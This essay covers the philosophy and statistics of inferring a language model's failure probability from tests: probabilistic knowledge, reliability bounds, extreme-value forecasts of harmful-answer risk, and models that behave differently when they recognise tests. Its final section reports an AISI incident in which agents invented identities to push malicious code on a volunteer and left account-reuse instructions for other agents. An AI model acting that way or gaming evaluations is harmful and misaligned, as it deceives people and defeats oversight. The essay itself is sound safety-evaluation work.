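Moss uses "knowledge" because a credence can be justified and still be right by luck. Schimmelpfennig (2023) gives an example in *Probabilistic Truth, Relativism, and Objective Chance*. Alice's town council writes that it has entered her in a lottery by drawing a ball from an urn with 999 losing balls and one winning ball. The council is lying, because it planned a pleasant surprise with 999 winning balls and one losing ball. But some annoyed secretaries secretly reversed the numbers for a few draws, including Alice's. Alice concludes from the letter that she probably lost. Her credence matches the real chance before the draw, but only by luck, as with the person who read the stopped clock.

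### Can a credence be true?

Knowledge requires truth, and it is unclear what would make "it probably refused" true when the model has either refused or failed. Moss answers that calling this claim true adds nothing to saying that the model probably refused.

A sceptic might object that a coin that landed heads isn't 50% likely to have landed heads, and neither is one that landed tails. Since the coin landed one way or the other, "it is 50% likely that it landed heads" must be false. Moss replies that the sceptic confuses two claims. It is certain that the coin landed either heads or tails, but the sceptic has to assume that it is either certain that it landed heads or certain that it landed tails. MacFarlane accepts this reply but points out a further difficulty. When Ruth reads the answer, she will come to know either that the model certainly refused or that it certainly didn't. Both contradict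 "it is 99.9% likely that it refused". If she knows the 99.9% claim now, it is true, so she must expect that reading the answer will give her a false belief.

MacFarlane prefers to treat a claim's truth as relative to the information of whoever is judging it. Ruth's present and later beliefs are then each true relative to the information she has at the time. Moss rejects relative truth.

Schimmelpfennig raises another sceptical argument about Thilo, who holds one of a thousand lottery tickets and hasn't heard the result. If Thilo knows he has probably lost, he should be able to know it isn't certain that he has won. But if his ticket may have won, it is unclear how he could rule out that his win is certain. Moss replies that people can usually ignore the possibility of a winning ticket. Schimmelpfennig objects that lottery players are well aware of it. It would also be odd if Thilo could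 ignore it while believing he has *probably* lost, but not while believing he has *certainly* lost.

Her own solution combines relative truth with Lewis's Principal Principle. She measures a credence against the chance at the earliest time for which the judge's evidence is admissible. For someone who hasn't heard the result, that time is just before the draw, when Thilo's chance of losing was 99.9%. Relative to that chance, it is true that he has probably lost and false that he has certainly won. Until Ruth reads the answer, her credence of 0.999 likewise counts as true relative to her own evidence.

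A colleague who has already read a forbidden answer would have to call Ruth's belief false. Schimmelpfennig accepts the parallel result for Thilo, but adds that Thilo's evidence didn't mislead him, since it gave him the right chance. This seems a fair description of Ruth too, though it means that whether she knew depends on who is asking.

### Can a credence be safe?

The safety condition on belief is hard to apply to credences because it requires that a belief not be false in any close possible world. *Mighty Knowledge* describes Moss's attempt to apply this condition to probabilistic beliefs. On her account, "it is 50% likely that the coin landed heads" is true at a world if that world is 50% likely to be one where the coin landed heads.

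But there is surely a close world where the coin landed tails, and that world has no chance of being one where it landed heads, so the belief is false there and therefore unsafe. Moss replies that whether the belief is true there depends on how we describe the world. It is false if we describe the world as the one most like ours except that the coin landed tails, but it can be true if we describe the same world as the one where someone flipped the coin a little harder.

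MacFarlane thinks this concedes too much, because it lets a sceptic destroy knowledge just by describing a possibility. If someone tells a ticket holder that her ticket could easily have won, she can reply that she bought it because she had imagined exactly that, and that she still knows it probably lost. He suggests giving up safety for such beliefs and finding another way to exclude luck. One option, suggested by Alice's case, is to require that the credence couldn't easily have been far from the real chance. Alice's credence fails this test, but the credence of a tester who has carefully measured the model's failure rate passes. That requirement doesn't cover cases like the patchy model, where the relevant credence isn't an estimate of each query's chance.

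### What Ruth and Felix may say

Williamson defends the rule that people should assert only what they know. By this rule, Felix may say that between 800 and 1,200 queries will fail, and Ruth may say that each has a 0.1% chance of failing. If Moss is right, Ruth may also say, after the model has answered, that it probably refused. She may say "It will refuse the next one" only if she can know this despite a 0.1% chance of error.

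Moss has another explanation of flat statements, which Easwaran (2018) finds attractive in *Probabilistic Knowledge*, a review of her book. On this account, "It will refuse" strictly expresses certainty, but people often speak loosely. Just as they can say "The meeting starts at 3:00" if it starts close enough to 3:00 for present purposes, they can say "It will refuse" if they are close enough to certain. Adding "for sure" demands more precision, as adding "exactly" does for the meeting.

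This answers Felix's argument that he has only combined Ruth's statements. If a carpenter says that each of a thousand planks is a metre long, to the nearest centimetre, the planks laid end to end could be up to five metres longer or shorter than a kilometre. Small departures from certainty add up in the same way. Ruth can loosely say of each query that the model will refuse it, but a 37% chance that it will refuse all thousand isn't close to certainty by any ordinary standard.

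### Acting on knowledge or on probabilities

A similar rule for action says that people should rely only on what they know. On the rival view, a person needs only credences and values. For each option, she multiplies the value of each possible result by her credence in it and adds up the products. She then chooses the option with the highest total.

Moss's theory brings the two views closer, because it allows that people can know probabilities. In Easwaran's example, someone who knows that a restaurant is *probably* to the left has a good reason not to walk right, even if she doesn't know where it is. The views can still differ when a credence is justified but isn't knowledge. Suppose that 60% of the crowd at a rodeo climbed the fence to avoid paying, and the organisers want to sue Elwood, an arbitrary member of the audience. A civil court asks only whether he more likely than not did it.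 On Moss's view, as MacFarlane explains it, a credence of 0.6 is justified, but the organisers don't *know* he is 60% likely to have climbed the fence, because they can't rule out that he is an exception. Someone who thinks that action requires only probabilities needs another reason not to sue him, such as the injustice of suing people who paid.

When harms add up, the expected number of failures is the relevant quantity. Suppose a company will send the model a million queries and each failure costs £50 to put right. A filter would cost £30,000 and stop 80% of the failures. Without it, the company expects 1,000 failures, which cost £50,000. With it, the company expects 200 failures, which cost £10,000, for a total of £40,000, so the filter is worth buying. The aggregate risk, the probability of at least one failure, would be useless for this decision because it is almost 100% with or without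 the filter.

The expected cost depends only on the sum of the per-query probabilities, so it would be the same if the failures had a shared cause. But with the faulty update, the company would usually pay nothing and, on one such day in a thousand, face a bill of £50 million. If that bill would bankrupt the company, the total harm is no longer just the sum of the individual harms.

Suppose another company is offered a contract for a thousand queries, worth £200,000. It will lose its licence, worth £5 million, if the model gives a single forbidden answer, and further failures will do no extra harm. The aggregate risk is 63%, so the expected loss is about £3.2 million, and the company should turn the contract down. Even if the filter were free, using it would leave a risk of 18% and an expected loss of about £900,000. To break even, the company needs an aggregate risk of at most 4%, which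 means a model that fails no more than about once in 24,500 queries. The risk of bankruptcy may be a reason to demand even better odds. If failures came only from the faulty update, the aggregate risk would be 0.1% and the expected loss only £5,000.

Each query brings in £200 for the second company, but it also carries a 0.1% chance of losing £5 million, which is an expected loss of £5,000. Even the first query is therefore a bad bet. The company could still be tempted to send it if it decides one query at a time, since the model will almost certainly refuse. If Ruth knows that the model will refuse, the knowledge rule seems to let her send the query.

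A defender of the knowledge rule can reply that, when so much depends on it, Ruth doesn't know that the model will refuse. This reply relies on "pragmatic encroachment", the idea that practical stakes affect knowledge. Easwaran thinks Moss's account of loose speech explains such cases better. On that account, 99.9% isn't close enough to certainty with £5 million at stake. On either view, Ruth has to compare the probability of failure with its cost before she can tell whether she may rely on a refusal.

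## From test results to a per-query probability

So far Ruth and Felix have known the model's chance of failure, or at least a few values it might have, but a real developer has only test results. Suppose a tester draws a thousand queries at random from those the model will receive, samples one answer to each, and finds no forbidden answers. A model that fails on average once in a thousand queries passes this test 37% of the time, so passing doesn't show that the model never fails.

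### No failures in n tests

The tester can at least rule out high failure rates. A model that fails on 1% of queries would get through a thousand without a failure only about once in 23,000 attempts. To find an upper bound, she looks for the failure probability *p* at which a clean record would have had a chance of just 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

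p ≈ 3/n

After a thousand tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. Felix needed a rate of one failure in 100 million queries to be 99% confident of a million refusals. To bring the bound down to that rate, the tester would need 300 million such tests. If she sees one failure in n tests, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

Statisticians call this a 95% confidence bound. If the true rate is above 3/n, a clean record will occur less than 5% of the time. The 95% describes this method and is not a credence that this particular model's rate is below 0.3%. The bound applies only to the average rate over the pool of queries, so it doesn't show whether a model is like the one in the running example or the patchy one.

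Even if the true failure rate is no higher than 0.3%, the chance of at least one failure in the next thousand queries could be as high as 95%.

### The next million queries

To arrive at a credence about future queries, the tester needs a *prior*, which is a set of credences about p before she sees any results. The simplest prior treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean tests, her credence that the next m queries will also be clean should then be:

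(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

We can derive the formula without calculus. Suppose p is a random number between 0 and 1, each query gets its own random number in the same range, and a query fails if its number is below p. Each query then fails with probability p. The first n queries are all clean exactly when p is the smallest of the n + 1 numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability is 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, the probability that n + m queries are all clean is 1/(n + m + 1), and dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the formula.

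After a thousand clean tests, the tester's credence in a refusal on the next query is 99.9%. Her credence in refusals on all of the next thousand queries is 50%, and on all of the next million it is 0.1%. With this prior, a long clean record gives about even odds of another clean run of the same length. To be 99% confident of a clean run of m queries, she needs 99m − 1 clean tests, or about 99 million for a run of a million.

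### How much depends on the prior

The uniform prior looks neutral, but it is very pessimistic about a model that developers have trained to refuse. Before any tests, it gives a credence of 99% to failure rates above 1%, and it leads the tester to expect a failure on half of all queries. She might instead spread her credence evenly over orders of magnitude, so that a rate between one in a billion and one in 100 million is as likely as one between 10% and 100%. Or she might keep the uniform prior but reserve a credence of 1% for the possibility that the model practically never fails. Here is what each prior implies after the same thousand clean tests:

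| Prior | Next thousand clean | Next million clean |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| Even over orders of magnitude, from one in a billion to 1 | 95% | 48% |
| 99% uniform, 1% that the model practically never fails | 95.5% | 91% |

The third prior has such a large effect because a practically perfect model was certain to pass all 1,000 tests, while under the uniform prior the probability of that result was only 1/1,001. The result therefore raises the tester's confidence that the model is practically perfect from 1% to 91%.

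The priors disagree so much about the next million queries because a thousand tests contain almost no information about very small failure rates. A model that fails once in 10,000 queries would pass all thousand tests 90% of the time, and one that fails once in a billion would almost always pass them. The tester's view about which of the two she has must therefore come mostly from something other than the tests. Lewis's wariness about principles of indifference matters here. Assuming that all random seeds are equally likely was harmless, but two ways of treating all failure rates as equally likely give credences in a million queries without failure that differ by a factor of almost 500.

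### The argument from conventional software

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft and nuclear reactors long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of a thousand aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years.

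The record can also be measured in hours instead of queries. If an observer starts with a certain kind of complete ignorance and sees no failures in t₀ hours, the probability of another t hours without a failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is almost the same formula as for queries. To have even odds of another billion hours without a failure, she must first watch the system run for a billion hours without one, which would take about 114,000 years.

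An observer who starts out more optimistic needs less testing, but her conclusion then rests mostly on her initial optimism. In the simplest version of the model, every hour without a failure adds one hour to her median estimate of the time to the next failure. If she needs a median of a million hours and tests for only a thousand, she must have started with a median of 999,000.

Littlewood and Strigini therefore ask what could justify such a strong prior. One candidate is a good track record. If a company's last ten systems all met their reliability targets, and the observer starts with a uniform prior over the company's success rate, the probability that the next system will meet its target is only 11/12. Another candidate is a formal proof that the program is correct, but a proof applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, which may leave out something important. They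 conclude that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to support claims about extremely low failure rates.

Fixing bugs as they appear also brings diminishing returns, because bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In testing data from one command and control system, total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the repaired program needs further testing before we can be confident in it. This problem seems at least as serious for a language model, since retraining it to fix one failure can change its answers to other queries.

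The same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long direct testing would take. If a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a tester with a single copy would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years. They also extrapolated the rate at which six experimental programs improved. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

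Their argument has an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. If a system responds only once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from over a million years to 16 days. Language models are somewhat like this, because developers can run many copies in parallel. If each test costs a tenth of a penny, 300 million tests cost £300,000, which a large company could afford.

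But someone or something also has to judge 300 million answers. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their argument and made a similar point about conventional software. Faster computers had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the testing equipment and the method of judging results mattered more. If a grader misses half of all forbidden answers at random, the upper bound after n apparently clean tests doubles to 6/n. If it never recognises a certain kind of forbidden answer, a clean record puts no bound on how often such answers occur.

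Littlewood and Strigini also explained that the lowest failure probability anyone can establish depends on the system, the evidence and the degree of confidence required. Their earlier paper had often been read as setting a fixed limit, such as one in 10,000, and they rejected that reading. Its basic conclusion still stood, however, because some requirements had become stricter and the ways to check them had not improved to match.

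### Measuring near misses

The 3/n bound uses only one fact about each test, whether the answer was a failure. With a language model, a tester can also estimate the query's chance of failure, called its elicitation probability, even if none of the sampled answers is a failure. Queries with failure chances of one in a thousand and one in a trillion will both usually produce a refusal, but the first is much closer to failing.

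Jones and colleagues use these near misses to forecast failures that don't appear in testing. They assume that test queries and later queries come from the same source. They measure how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of queries, and extend the trend.

The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. It first converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

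ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three kinds of distribution, and Jones and colleagues argue that the Gumbel distribution is the right one here. It implies that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ rises:

log(share of queries above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

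They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the worst of n queries, they find the score that a fraction 1/n of queries should exceed and convert it back into a probability.

Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, −log p shrinks by a constant factor, where p is the elicitation probability of the worst query. Suppose that one query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in a thousand has a probability of at least one in 10,000. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. If the pattern continues, it falls to 2.67 at one query in 10,000 and to 1.78 at one in 100,000. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. A test that sampled each of the first thousand queries once would almost certainly have shown no failures.

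### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues then measured the elicitation probabilities for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They mostly measured the probability of one specified harmful text, or of a key word in it. They could calculate this from the model's token probabilities, so they didn't need to sample enormous numbers of answers.

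They forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 queries from test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000. They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so extrapolates from typical queries as well as extreme ones. Over all settings, 72% of their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value, and 86% did when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. Their method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

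The average forecast was nonetheless off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the baseline. If 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of over 3,000. The average absolute error was below 0.02, so many of these large errors probably involve tiny probabilities, such as one in a trillion instead of one in a billion. Such errors matter little for a thousand queries but could matter a great deal for billions.

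Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure. They drew simulated elicitation probabilities from the test results and the extended tail, then combined them. With 1,000 test queries and up to 500,000 later ones, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

A specified text is only one of many possible harmful answers, so a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled answers and checked for a key word anywhere in them. It used 100 answers per query, or 500 where failures were very rare. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by an average of 17 percentage points. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would fail more than half the time.

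Another experiment varied the system prompt, the background instructions that assign the model a role, instead of the request. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts and asked the model multiple-choice questions on topics such as avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller when no system prompt in the test set had raised that probability above one half, with average errors of 14 points for the forecasts and 18 for the baseline. Developers most need a forecast in these cases. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to what a model does in more open-ended situations.

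The results come from models released in 2024, and the largest deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test set. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend further but couldn't check this, because measuring the true risk would have taken millions or billions of queries. Since each forecast depends on only ten queries, an unrepresentative test set can easily distort it. If the most dangerous kind of query is too rare to appear in the test set, the line through the ten highest scores may have the wrong slope.

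### Later work on rare failures

Later research has tried to test these forecasts, reduce the computation they need, or change the model so that they work better. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) started with 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, and used harm estimates for 30% of the resulting 7,725 queries to forecast the other 70%. If F is the share of queries whose risk is at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. The forecasts were reliable at several thresholds. But they covered only a little over twice as many queries as they were based on, which is a much easier extrapolation than predicting 90,000 queries from 900. If paraphrases of the same request fell into both sets, the forecasts were also partly tested on familiar requests.

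*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the model itself to make extreme-value forecasts more accurate. During training, the researchers repeatedly split the tasks at random into a small set for making the forecast and a large set that simulates deployment. More accurate forecasts could help a developer plan for failures even if the model fails just as often, but a model with predictable failures isn't necessarily safer.

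The main alternative to extrapolation is *importance sampling*. The tester samples from a modified model that fails more often, then corrects for the modification. Suppose that 20% of the modified model's answers are forbidden, and that each of these answers is 10,000 times less probable under the original model. The original model's failure rate on this query is then 0.2/10,000, or one in 50,000. A few hundred samples may be enough to estimate a rate that would otherwise take hundreds of thousands. But the original model may fail in ways that the modified one almost never does, in which case the estimate will usually be too low.

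In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues adapt techniques from statistical physics and chemistry to language models. They describe the field as still at an early stage. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) addresses models that developers have trained further for a particular purpose.

One can also search deliberately for queries that cause failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that this can show where and how a model fails without showing how probable the failure is in ordinary use. A search may find a failure that no user would ever trigger. It can also miss real failures by looking at the wrong kind of query, as Jones and colleagues note. OpenAI's simulations of deployment instead estimate how common a behaviour is among realistic prompts, but they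 lose resolution when the behaviour is rare enough.

### From tests to ordinary use

All these estimates assume that the test queries resemble the later ones. Suppose a model fails on one ordinary query in a million, but on 5% of queries with a certain unusual wording. If one test query in 100,000 has this wording, the overall failure rate in testing is about one in 670,000. If the wording spreads until 1% of users' queries have it, the rate rises to about one in 2,000, even though the model hasn't changed and every measurement in the test was correct.

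A developer who has a separate failure rate for each kind of query can correct for a new mixture by reweighting the average, but only if she has tested every kind of query in it. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the reliability of conventional software, too, always depends on where people use it. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

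Users who adapt make the problem worse, because the failures they find change the mixture of queries. Someone who finds a wording that works can reuse it and share it with others. Random testing of the patchy model gives a failure rate of one in a thousand, but a user who has found a query on which it always fails can get a forbidden answer each time they send it. The simulated attackers in the experiments on dangerous substances didn't learn from the model's answers.

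A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose Ruth is 99% confident that the model fails on one query in a thousand, in tests and in use, and 1% confident that it never fails when it recognises a test but fails on 10% of users' queries. Her credence that it will fail on a user's next query should be about 0.2%. She then sees the model pass a thousand tests, all of which it could have recognised. Passing them all was certain under the second hypothesis but had a 37% chance under the first. Her confidence in the second hypothesis should rise to 2.7%, and her credence that the model will fail on the user's query to 0.36%.

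So in this case the clean tests should make Ruth *more* worried about ordinary use. If she were also unsure of the ordinary failure rate, the tests could lower her estimate of it, which might outweigh this effect. But no number of clean tests could distinguish a model that almost never fails anywhere from one that almost never fails when it detects a test. For that, she would need tests the model can't distinguish from ordinary use, or evidence from ordinary use.

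In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) argue that evaluations that detect no bad behaviour do not guarantee safety. They propose estimating an upper bound on the probability of harm before each action and blocking the action if the bound is too high. They illustrate this with a committee whose members have different theories about the world, one of which is correct. A majority vote can fail if the member with the correct theory is in the minority, while always following the most pessimistic member may be needlessly cautious. Their method multiplies each theory's probability, given the data, by the probability of harm under that theory, and uses the probability of harm from the theory with the highest product.

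For Ruth after the clean tests, this product is about 0.001 for the hypothesis that the model behaves the same everywhere, and 0.0027 for the hypothesis that it recognises tests. The method would therefore use a failure probability of 10% for the user's query, far above her credence of 0.36%. Bengio and colleagues prove that such a bound eventually holds if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and the true theory had a non-zero prior probability. They treat other kinds of data separately. The method still needs a prior, since it doesn't protect against a danger that none of the theories includes.

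Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could also apply their forecasts to queries that arrive during deployment. This reduces the difference between the tested queries and the real ones, and it could warn of a rising risk before a failure occurs. But it can't help with the initial decision to release the model.

### Ten runs out of 122

A case from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, shows how much can go wrong when turning a count of failures into a probability. AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests in July 2026 in which AI agents worked on simulated cybersecurity challenges. Across 122 runs with seven models, the investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations, all in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious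 code, but he refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

The natural unit here is the run, and 10 out of 122 is 8.2%. If the runs were independent with equal chances, a 95% confidence interval would extend from about 4.5% to 14%. The results for separate models differ widely, however:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
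| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5% to 14% |

The overall rate depends on how often AISI happened to run each model, so it isn't a good estimate for any single model. The 44 clean runs don't show that the other five models are safe, especially since each averaged only about nine runs.

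It makes even less sense to count the 19 actions as independent events. According to AISI, they formed a few connected patterns of behaviour, and most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The runs weren't fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. This dependence makes the true uncertainty larger than the intervals show. If the 122 runs carried only as much information as 61 independent ones, the overall interval would widen to roughly 3.5% to 18%.

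The conditions also differed from ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But some agents took unsanctioned actions even when they had the instructions they needed.

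It is unclear whether test recognition would raise or lower the figures. AISI couldn't determine when the agents understood that their actions had real effects, or how far they believed the scenario was fictional. They might behave better in ordinary use if they had thought the people involved were fictional, or worse if they had suspected that someone was watching.

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. Its investigators said they couldn't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings. Estimating it for ordinary use would require a sample of ordinary runs with the usual filters on. Even if the behaviour didn't occur in a thousand independent runs of that kind, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%.
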